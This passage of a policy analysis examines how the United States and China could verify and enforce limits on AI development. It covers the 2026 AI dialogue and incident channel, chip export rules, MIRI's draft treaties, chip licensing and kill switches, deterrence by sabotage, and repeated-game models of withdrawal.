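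After the September summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two presidents had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. In October, however, the Chinese commerce ministry was still calling the talks the "China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism".

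The United States and China seem to want to discuss different things in their AI dialogue. In a protest against an American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products, the Chinese ministry urged Washington to lift the restrictions and "make good use of" the dialogue. This suggests that Beijing sees it partly as a place to complain about American sanctions. The White House described it as a place to discuss risks and benefits. An "exchange of views" could cover either, and it obliges neither government to disclose anything or change its conduct. On 17 November, Bloomberg reported that officials were still expected to hold the first AI dialogue.

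The duties attached to the incident channel are also unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. In the AI case, A could call to ask about the undeclared cluster, and B could decline to answer. This happened on a military line in February 2023, when China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

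After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and, much more narrowly, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding appears to extend that idea beyond nuclear arms.

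Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is hard to see how anyone could monitor it, because an outside observer watching a drone strike could not tell whether an officer had weighed the decision or merely approved a machine's choice.

Military contacts have meanwhile become more regular. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but differences within the American administration have slowed it. These contacts are useful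 but easy to cancel. In August 2022 China called off the maritime safety meetings after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

### The truce and the chip rule

The trade truce has more force than any of the AI arrangements, although it is only a set of matching suspensions. The United States has lowered tariffs and China has postponed export controls on rare earths, both until 10 January 2027. China also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in response to American chip controls. That suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but China extended it three days earlier, bringing it into line with the rest of the truce.

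A government that thinks the other has broken the truce can let its own suspension run out. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* points out that Beijing could have retaliated this way without announcing any new restriction. The restrictions then return by default, as UN sanctions on Iran did under snapback, but no notice or vote is needed.

The US Commerce Department had just issued a rule that China regarded as a provocation. The rule, issued on 16 November, is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip controls by renting American chips in other countries. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* describes its main parts. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.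 Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, with exemptions for many American companies. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get approval.

The Chinese commerce ministry replied the next day that the rule departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state". It said China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry uses "countermeasures" for retaliation in general, so it was not necessarily claiming that the rule broke international law. Bessent defended the restrictions after the Shenzhen summit. The two governments have no shared forum that can decide what the leaders' consensus covers, so both positions can stand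 indefinitely.

Beijing had not retaliated by 25 November. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, but "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move goes further.

The Board of Trade, which the two governments chartered in May, is unlikely to settle a dispute over AI compliance because its remit is trade in non-sensitive goods, which seems to exclude advanced chips. It held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two governments plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but left the final decision on those cuts, and on the future of the truce, to the December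 meeting in Miami.

### Which arrangements have a duty, a check or a remedy?

| Arrangement | Duty | Means of checking | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase One, 2020 | Purchases, tariff cuts and changes to Chinese rules | Trade statistics, regular meetings | Proportionate action by the complainant, withdrawal by the accused |
| Cyber understanding, 2015 | A political promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking | Each side's own intelligence | None |
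| Trade truce, to 10 January 2027 | Temporary suspension of tariffs and export controls | Each side's published rules | Letting the suspensions lapse |
| Board of Trade, 2026 | Tariff cuts planned, not yet final | Trade statistics, once the cuts take effect | None announced |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | To exchange views | None | None |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | None specified | None | None |
| Military AI understanding, 2026 | A reported promise to keep humans involved | None announced | None announced |

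The chip rule is not in the table because it is American law and China never agreed to it. But it is an example of the kind of remedy the two governments rely on most, control over goods the other needs. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting overseas data centres and another 7% through smuggling. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips. Last year China's export controls helped push Washington to back down in the trade war.

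Either government could use these controls to enforce an AI agreement because, unlike Security Council measures, they need no one else's vote. They would work quickly on new supplies, but not on chips already in B's hidden cluster. The United States is also using this leverage before any agreement exists. Bessent says that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, and that Chinese orders for it have been scarce while China builds up its own suppliers. If the United States already withholds its best chips, it will have fewer left to withhold after a Chinese breach, unless the agreement first restores some of those sales.

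## What do draft AI agreements propose?

The United States and China have not negotiated limits on AI, but researchers have drafted agreements with inspections, deadlines and penalties. One of the most complete is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. MIRI's leaders expect it to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. The draft would delay superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign now, and they say many of their numbers are guesses.

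### A council of two

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap in the hypothetical agreement between A and B. Some existing models exceeded that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either can refuse. Owners must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors monitor continuously.

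An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, sets policy under the agreement. A technical body under a Director-General handles monitoring. The Council makes its "proactive" decisions by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Under Article XIV, only the Council can amend the agreement, also by consensus, though other states may send it suggestions. Other states therefore could not outvote the two powers or remove their vetoes later.

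Scher and colleagues chose this structure because no AI agreement would work without both the United States and China, and because a small Council can act quickly. Consensus is a sensible rule for approving training runs, because a disagreement stops the run. But when one member accuses the other, the same rule lets the accused member block the inspection.

### From accusation to penalty

Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets short deadlines. If state A suspects state B of a violation, it notifies B, the Director-General and the Council. B must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues halved that because digital developments spread so fast. If the explanation does not satisfy A, the Council can call for documents, hold closed technical sessions or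 order a challenge inspection. B must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves.

If the Council agreed at once, inspectors could be inside about six days after the accusation, whereas the talks in the Phase One trade agreement take about 90 days. If B's hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s had begun its five-week run on the day of the accusation, the run would still have four weeks to go when they arrived. Under the draft's lower cap of 10^24 FLOP, however, the same cluster could exceed the limit in under three hours at full speed, or in about eight hours at a third of full speed. No inspection could prevent that, so the draft relies on finding every large cluster beforehand. A group of 16 H100s, the largest that may go unmonitored, would need about two years at full speed to reach the cap.

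If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include force.

B could block all of this. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of a Council on which B sits, and the draft does not exclude an accused member from the vote. It is slightly unclear whether a finding of violation counts as a "proactive" decision, but the draft gives no other voting rule for one. Even if B agreed to an inspection, it would still have to approve the inspectors. Requiring the accused to abstain would not solve the problem, because in a Council of two the accuser would then decide alone. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the chemical treaty but reversed the treaty's default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it.

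So the draft recreates the veto inside the new body, although some fact-finding could continue despite it. Under Article X, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, and the technical body must pass them everything it learns, unfiltered. Neither may interfere with the other's satellites or hide activity from them. B could stop A from getting an official verdict, but not from seeing the inspectors' records of B's declared sites. Refusing an inspection would make B look guilty, since an innocent B could usually clear itself within days, but an innocent B might still refuse in order to protect a military site.

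One clause in Scher and colleagues' draft shows how to avoid the deadlock. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can change the limits on training runs and clusters immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The agreement could also let challenge inspections begin immediately and end only if both powers told the inspectors to leave. The draft does not extend the Director-General's power that far.

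### A council that votes by majority

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It shares most of its wording with the draft by Scher and colleagues, but its Executive Council has fifteen members, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten others elected for two-year terms. Eight votes are enough to order a challenge inspection, a majority decides whether a state has broken the treaty, and no member has a veto.

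Under these rules, the Council could find against B even if B objected. B could still obstruct an inspection by rejecting the inspectors, because this version also requires the inspected state to approve them. The two sides are meant to keep lists of acceptable inspectors, but these would help only if B had already accepted enough names.

Like the Baruch Plan of 1946, the majority version asks a great power to accept the judgment of a body in which its rival might have more allies. Scher and colleagues write that powerful states will join only if an agreement serves their security and economic interests, and their two-member Council reflects that. The two MIRI drafts show that anyone writing an AI agreement must choose between a body that can find the United States or China in violation and one that both are likely to join.

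### Protective Actions

Both drafts also let a state act without the Council. Under Article XII, a state with "credible evidence" that another is trying to build superintelligence may take Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate. These include hacking to sabotage AI development, seizing chips, and using military force to destroy AI hardware. They are a last resort, normally taken only after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but a state can skip those steps in an emergency. The state must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and must stop once the threat has ended.

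B could veto any binding measure in the Security Council, but A does not need anyone's permission to go further. The draft does not define credible evidence, and Article II lightens A's burden of proof by providing that any unauthorised AI development above the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A would not have to prove B's intent, but it would need evidence of both a hidden building and a training run.

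Other members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it. Phase One had a similar rule for penalties imposed in good faith. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. In the version by Scher and colleagues, this review also requires consensus, so A could block a finding that its attack was unjustified, just as B could block a finding about the cluster.

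Scher and colleagues defend Article XII by arguing that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty's terms. Other agreements leave this implicit. They argue that writing it down makes the threat clearer to a would-be violator and allows the treaty to limit the use of force. They also hope that quick deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act.

The legal basis for using force is weak. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Governments disagree about whether a state may strike first against an imminent attack, and a training run is much further from an attack than an army at the border is. Signatories could not settle the question among themselves by treaty, because Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under any other treaty.

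The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite do not help much in a US–China dispute. They cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the bombing of Iran in June 2025, and Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel. In all three cases the attackers had nuclear weapons and the target did not. China could answer an attack on its data centres with an attack on American ones, or with something worse, and the United States could do the same to China. A promise not to retaliate would be hard to keep after such an attack.

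False accusation is an equally serious risk, as the fruitless search for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion showed. Under Article XII, a government that misread satellite images could attack first and explain afterwards. If A bombed the suspected cluster, inspectors might lose access to the site, as they did in Iran, and A might never learn whether it had been right.

### Proposals that leave the dispute open

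Other researchers have focused on controlling chips or detecting cheating. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an inspectorate like the IAEA, together with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. Members of the agreement could register advanced chips, audit the chips' owners and perhaps build in ways to restrict the chips remotely. Such an agreement would put most of its pressure on countries that import their chips, and less on the United States or on a China that made its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise finds that shared export controls would be difficult to keep effective against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

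*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares enforcement with taxation. Withholding tax from wages prevents evasion, and collecting back taxes corrects it. For AI, limits built into chips would prevent a forbidden training run, and regulators would seize illegal chips or fine data centres after a violation. A government can impose these penalties on a company, but no regulator has that power over the United States or China.

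*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections, and four include kill switches, which can shut chips down. One of the eight is the Oxford Martin School's July 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, on how states could check compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as including inspections, proofs of what a chip has computed and licences built into chips, but not kill switches. They consider only whether the technical measures would work, and leave out institutions, dispute resolution and penalties.

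This focus is reasonable, because a violation has to be found before it can be punished. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals pay more attention to controlling declared chips than to finding hidden ones, and that finding hidden chips will be the first task to become impossible as dangerous models need less computing power. The research group Epoch AI, looking only for large sites, found the buildings that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They would probably spot B's cluster, which is ten times that size, but not a cluster of 1,000 chips. Even that smaller cluster would be more than 60 times the limit in MIRI's drafts.

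### Keys to each other's chips

An agreement could also let each power switch off the other's chips. This would change the voting problem, because a state that disagrees could shut down the other's chips instead of blocking a penalty.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The chip's owner or a group of states could set the rules for that processor. The third part of the same series, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), explains how the two blocs could use such chips to restrain each other. Each chip would need a regularly renewed operating licence, signed with a government's cryptographic key. If the signature did not arrive, the chip would lock when the old licence ran out.

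A related proposal, from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is for chips that run a computation only after every party has signed it. The paper compares them with permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Governments use those locks to control their own weapons, and none has given the codes to a rival, so the comparison is better evidence that such chips could be built than that rival governments would agree to use them.

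Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches and shared licences in their notes but not in the articles. Article VII does let the Executive Council deactivate chips remotely, but the Council acts by consensus, so B would have to agree to the deactivation of its own chips.

The effect of licences depends on how many signatures each chip needs. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of the major powers might be enough. B could then sign for its own chips, and A could do nothing about the hidden cluster. If each chip needed a signature from every major power, A could stop B's chips by not signing. The table shows which side would prevail if A accused B and B objected.

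| Rule | Votes or signatures needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council sanctions | Nine votes and no veto | No penalty |
| MIRI draft, Council of two | Consensus of the United States and China | No inspection, finding or penalty |
| MIRI draft, Protective Actions | None | A may act on its own judgment |
| Book's draft, fifteen-member Council | Eight votes for an inspection | Depends on the other members |
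| Chip licence that any one power can sign | B's own signature | B's chips keep running |
| Chip licence that all powers must sign | A's signature as well as B's | B's chips stop when the licence expires |

The last rule resembles snapback, because a disagreement restores the restriction. It also removes one weakness of the Iranian version, since no government would have to carry out the penalty. The rule's effect depends heavily on how long the licence lasts. Aarne and Petrie discuss updates to firmware, the chip's built-in software, that expire after one to three months. A 30-day licence would run out before B's five-week training run ended, but a three-month licence could cover the whole run.

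Licences have advantages over sanctions or force. Refusing to sign one does not kill anyone, and the refusing state can reverse its decision by signing. A refusal can also be narrow. If B said that some of its chips had gone missing, A could withhold signatures for those chips alone, without accusing B of lying. Aarne and Petrie would also let small clusters and certain approved computations keep running whatever happened, so that a dispute about one data centre did not shut down ordinary services. The kill switches in Scher and colleagues' notes are blunter, since either side could permanently shut off the other's clusters.

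The most obvious objection is that neither side would trust the lock. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two American encryption standards. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. If Beijing was worried about hidden controls in chips it bought, it would be unlikely to welcome official ones.

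Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two blocs could design the locks together, or fit each chip with two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if the processors disagreed. Random testing would also help. If inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and a better than 99% chance of catching a batch of 5,000. None of this exists yet at the scale an agreement would need, and early versions may have to be less secure.

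Locks also can't restrict chips that don't have them. Millions are already in use, and a state with its own factories could make more. B's hidden cluster would probably consist of such chips, because a government planning to cheat would not build with hardware that its rival could switch off. So an agreement would still need inspectors and a record of who has which chips. More dangerously, one side might find a flaw that lets it unlock its own chips while the other's remain locked. If updates needed everyone's signature, that side could also refuse to sign the repair. Aarne and Petrie think this risk alone could make such agreements unacceptable to major states.

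A could also misuse its keys by switching off B's chips over a trade dispute or just before a war, but B would hold keys to A's chips and could respond in kind. Both countries would then have idle data centres, which is a much better outcome than a missile exchange. If the agreement exists to stop dangerous training, idle data centres would also serve that purpose. The country with more computing power would lose more, and Aarne and Petrie expect the lagging side to use the threat of a shutdown to make the leader slow down or share its technology. That makes the idea attractive to the lagging country, but the leader would be hard to persuade unless it is itself afraid of where the race is going.

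### Deterrence by sabotage

The remaining alternative needs no agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival powers can already deter each other by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the principle that neither nuclear power will strike first if the other can destroy it in return.

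Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that if one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would expect to be dominated if it succeeded, or endangered by an uncontrolled system if it failed. The rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it finished, and the state, knowing this, would hold back. Sabotage could range from spying and covert tampering with training runs to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling and, at the extreme, missile strikes. They recommend that governments make this ladder of escalation clear to one another and build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

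They also want chips that report their location and need regular authorisation to keep working. Their plan uses this to supplement export controls, so it would mainly restrain the chips' buyers. Aarne and Petrie's two-way licences would restrain both powers, and they describe such a scheme as a less explosive version of the same deterrence.

Sabotage is attractive in a dispute between veto holders because it requires no inspectorate, court or vote. Both sides could probably carry it out. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks that run American energy, water and transport systems in order to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. A cluster the size of B's needs roughly 100 megawatts of power, so an attacker could stop it by disabling a substation.

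The threat is harder to use well, because A would have to know about the project in time. Washington needed years of missile tests to be sure about the 9M729, whereas B's run takes five weeks. The threat might still deter a government that thought discovery was likely. But an important software advance would leave much less for satellites to see than a data centre does.

The line that B must not cross is also unclear. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but no particular training run is obviously a bid for dominance, so A might strike too early or wait too long. An agreed cap would help by giving both sides the same number to watch. The MIRI drafts combine such a cap with the threat of force in Article XII. The two powers could therefore treat sabotage as a backstop to an agreement. Each would still need a way to tell whether the other had exceeded the cap, and the accused power could dispute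 the finding.

There is little evidence that great powers are willing to attack each other's strategic projects. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration considered striking China's nuclear sites before it could build a bomb, and in 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react if Moscow struck them. Neither government attacked, though China was far weaker than both. The Stuxnet sabotage delayed Iran's uranium enrichment, but Iran replaced its centrifuges and continued. An attack could likewise set back an AI training run without ending the project, particularly if its developer had kept copies of the partly trained model elsewhere.

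Escalation is the most serious objection. Defenders of the idea can answer that the ladder starts with measures far short of war, and they are probably right that nobody would fire nuclear missiles over a single covert operation that damaged a cooling system. That is less certain for a series of operations, because the same break-in that could stop a data centre could also black out a city, and B's generals would have to guess which A intended. Covert sabotage is also a poor signal. B's engineers may blame a failed run on faulty hardware, in which case B learns nothing about A's red lines. They may also blame A for a real hardware fault, and B may then retaliate for an attack that never happened.

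No one could correct either mistake. Under the MIRI draft, A would at least have to publish its reasons and B would have had five days to explain itself, except in an emergency. Under deterrence by sabotage alone, A could act on suspicion. Each power would also have an incentive to protect its clusters by dispersing them, putting them underground and hiding their power supply, making them harder for the other side's satellites to find and count.

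## Would the threat of withdrawal deter cheating on AI limits?

Threatening to leave an agreement is safer than threatening to attack a data centre, and neither withdrawal nor sabotage requires a Security Council vote. But the threat of withdrawal deters only a government that wants to keep the agreement, and one that is already cheating may not want to keep it.

Fred Iklé, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, saw this problem in the early arms-control debates. In *After Detection* (1961), he complained that they dwelt on how to detect violations and neglected what would happen next. "What counts are the political and military consequences of a violation," he wrote (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009), because they decide whether the violator gains in the end.

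His RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) lists four possible consequences of a violation. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or take military measures that go further. Withdrawal mostly belongs with the restoring measures. If A left an AI agreement over B's hidden cluster, A could train whatever it would have trained without the agreement, but it would not get back the time it had lost.

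Governments nevertheless kept arguing about detection. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. That year's treaty did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. Agreeing on five inspections would still not have settled what either government would do if inspectors found evidence of a banned test.

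### Do states break treaties on purpose?

Whether a threat is needed depends on why states break their promises. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that states seldom do so deliberately. They attribute most apparent breaches to ambiguous treaty language, governments' limited capacity to carry out what they promised, and the time that large changes take. They compare treaties to speed limits. Most American drivers exceed the limit by a little, and the police tolerate it because the aim is to keep speeding within acceptable bounds.

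Each of these causes could arise under an AI agreement. The rules might be unclear about whether several linked data centres count as one cluster. A government might also fail to control its own companies. Chayes and Chayes point out that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably among the best able to police exports. If B's undeclared cluster belonged to a company that had misled its regulator, A's withdrawal would punish a government for being badly informed.

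They also argue that treaties survive serious breaches. Washington listed alleged Soviet violations year after year without making any serious move to withdraw. It treated even the Krasnoyarsk radar, which they consider a deliberate and egregious breach, as something to correct within the ABM Treaty. But they allow that a regime might collapse after a particularly egregious violation by a major player. A secret training run by the United States or China could well be such a violation.

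Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, reply that good compliance records are misleading because governments choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She counts about equally few mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments may comply without enforcement because they mostly promise things they would have done anyway. The SALT II agreement, for example, allowed the number of American and Soviet nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

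Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the larger the punishment needed to deter it. In their example, two countries would charge each other tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The threat of a two-period trade war can sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, and the threat of a permanent trade war can sustain a cut of at most about 37%. Some agreements are therefore too deep for any threat of collapse to prevent cheating.

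The best evidence for this view comes from the 1922 Washington naval treaty between the United States, Britain, Japan and other powers, which Downs and colleagues call the most ambitious arms agreement ever made. Japan broke it systematically and often in secret. The United States failed to detect most of the violations, and domestic politics kept American officials from responding effectively to those they knew of or suspected. The United States also cheated, on a smaller scale. Its aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga each displaced nearly 36,000 tons, when the limit was 33,000. On the other side, the START treaty cut nuclear warheads by about 40% with no provision for punishment, though Downs and colleagues suspect that the end of the Soviet system was responsible for much of the reduction.

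Both sides cite the case of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged between three and thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes credit the change of rule, because a port inspector can see a tank but not a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues stress that a port could then detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The explanations are compatible, and the case suggests that an AI agreement should regulate chips wherever it can, because it is much harder to see what a chip has computed.

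A cap on training runs would be a deep agreement, because both countries are spending heavily to do what it would forbid. Downs and colleagues are therefore a better guide than Chayes and Chayes to a large secret run, though a worse one to a missing form. When the inspectors first find the building, A can't tell which of the two violations it is dealing with.

### When is the threat of collapse enough?

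A simple repeated game shows what the threat of withdrawal has to achieve. The numbers in it are illustrative. In each period, a government earns R if both sides keep to the limits and T if it cheats undetected. Inspectors take n periods to catch a cheat, after which the agreement collapses for good and each side earns P per period. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. For each government, a payoff one period away counts only d times as much as the same payoff today, where d is less than 1.

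Keeping to the limits for ever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth T for n periods and P for ever after, which comes to [T(1 − d^n) + P·d^n]/(1 − d). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if

d^n ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is one half, and the condition holds for n up to about 6.6. If it took seven periods to catch a cheat, a state would gain more by cheating than by complying.

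This result is too optimistic. If a period is a year, the threat would deter B even if inspectors took six years to find its secret programme, because the game assumes that once A finds out, B immediately loses everything it gained by cheating. That is roughly true of cheating on tariffs, but here B would keep its trained model.

Suppose cheating has a probability q of giving B a lead that survives the collapse and is worth 6 a period for ever. A model that sped up B's later research might give it such a lead. If detection takes one period, cheating is worth 5 at once, plus 9 × (1 + 5q) from the following periods, where 9 is today's value of earning 1 in every later period. The total is 14 + 45q, compared with 30 for restraint, so cheating is worth more once q exceeds 16/45, or about 0.36.

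| Periods until detection | Value of cheating with no lasting lead (restraint is worth 30) | Periods of suspension needed to deter it | Chance of a lasting lead above which permanent collapse no longer deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 21 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 30.9 | No length is enough | Already fails at zero |

The table's third column assumes a milder punishment, in which A suspends the agreement temporarily. If inspectors catch B within one period and B gains no lasting lead, two periods of suspension deter cheating as reliably as permanent collapse. Mild punishments stop deterring cheating at much shorter detection delays than permanent collapse does.

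Nobody has a good estimate of q. Faster detection hardly helps if B already has the model, because even instant discovery would raise the tolerable q only from 0.36 to 0.40. Detection helps much more if it comes early enough to stop the run, since B then has no lead to keep. Daley writes that a regime that finds a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

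False alarms also weaken the threat. If inspectors wrongly accused an innocent government once every twenty periods on average, and each accusation ended the agreement, restraint would be worth about 24 instead of 30. The highest q at which the threat still deters cheating would fall to about 0.22. Promising to leave at the first sign of trouble makes compliance less attractive to the other side, which has to expect the agreement to end soon anyway.

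The game leaves out much, including the danger that led the two governments to sign. If B believed that a forbidden model might escape its control, T would be lower than R and B would comply without a threat. The numbers matter only for a government that thinks it could keep the model safe, or that doubts its rival will hold back.

### How long would a run take?

In the hypothetical case, B's 100,000 chips could finish the forbidden run in 11.6 days at full speed, or in about five weeks at a third of that speed. Either way, the run would be over before most of the procedures in earlier treaties had properly started. The table compares these two durations with the time governments have allowed for such procedures or have actually taken.

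| Step | Approximate length | Runs B could finish at full speed | Runs at a third of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation to inspectors on site, under MIRI's two-member draft | 6 days | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Snapback of UN sanctions on Iran | 30 days | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Romania's own discovery to its case before the IAEA Board | 7 weeks | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Notice to leave the NPT or New START | 3 months | 7.9 | 2.6 |
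| Notice to leave an AI agreement, as Finke proposes | 4 months | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Notice to leave the ABM Treaty | 6 months | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| North Korea's first inconsistencies to its first referral | 10 months | 26 | 9 |

Only the inspections in MIRI's draft would happen in time to stop a run that began on the day of the accusation, and B could block them.

The 12-day figure is optimistic from B's point of view. It assumes that every chip does useful work at close to its peak rate, that none breaks down and that the run succeeds at the first attempt. It leaves out the experiments developers run beforehand and the further training and testing needed to make a raw model useful. It also excludes the time needed to build the cluster. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and inspectors or satellites might detect the building site.

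Crossing the cap also would not by itself give B much of a lead. A run just over 10^26 would produce a model only slightly larger than those A may legally train. If B wanted to use ten times the permitted amount, the same cluster would need 116 days at full speed and almost a year at a third of that speed. A would therefore have more time than the 12-day figure suggests, provided it finds the cluster early.

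A cluster twice the size would also halve the time a training run takes, as would a training method that got the same result from half the computation. Daley adds that a government could spread a run across several firms or countries so that no single site looked suspicious. Newer models can also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without any new training run, so the cap would miss part of what it was meant to limit.

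### How much notice should a departing state give?

Finke's argument for a four-month notice period concerns a state outside the agreement rather than a member that cheats. In his scenario, a state that was far behind acquires enough chips to try to reach the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members would need to be free of their limits before the data centre was finished. He therefore takes the fastest construction time so far, about four months, as the longest notice they could safely accept. That is short for an international agreement. In a sample of 86 that he cites, only about 28% had a notice period of four months or less.

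Finke attaches several conditions to this. Construction could become faster, particularly if the agreement restricted smaller data centres. If the members could reliably monitor or prevent the growth of computing power elsewhere, they would see the danger coming and could accept a longer period. If no outside state could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. He points to the naval treaty of 1922, which no party could leave for about the first 14 years and which then required two years' notice. He considers it relatively successful. The treaty kept its members from leaving but did not make them comply, and Downs and colleagues count it among the worst cases of cheating.

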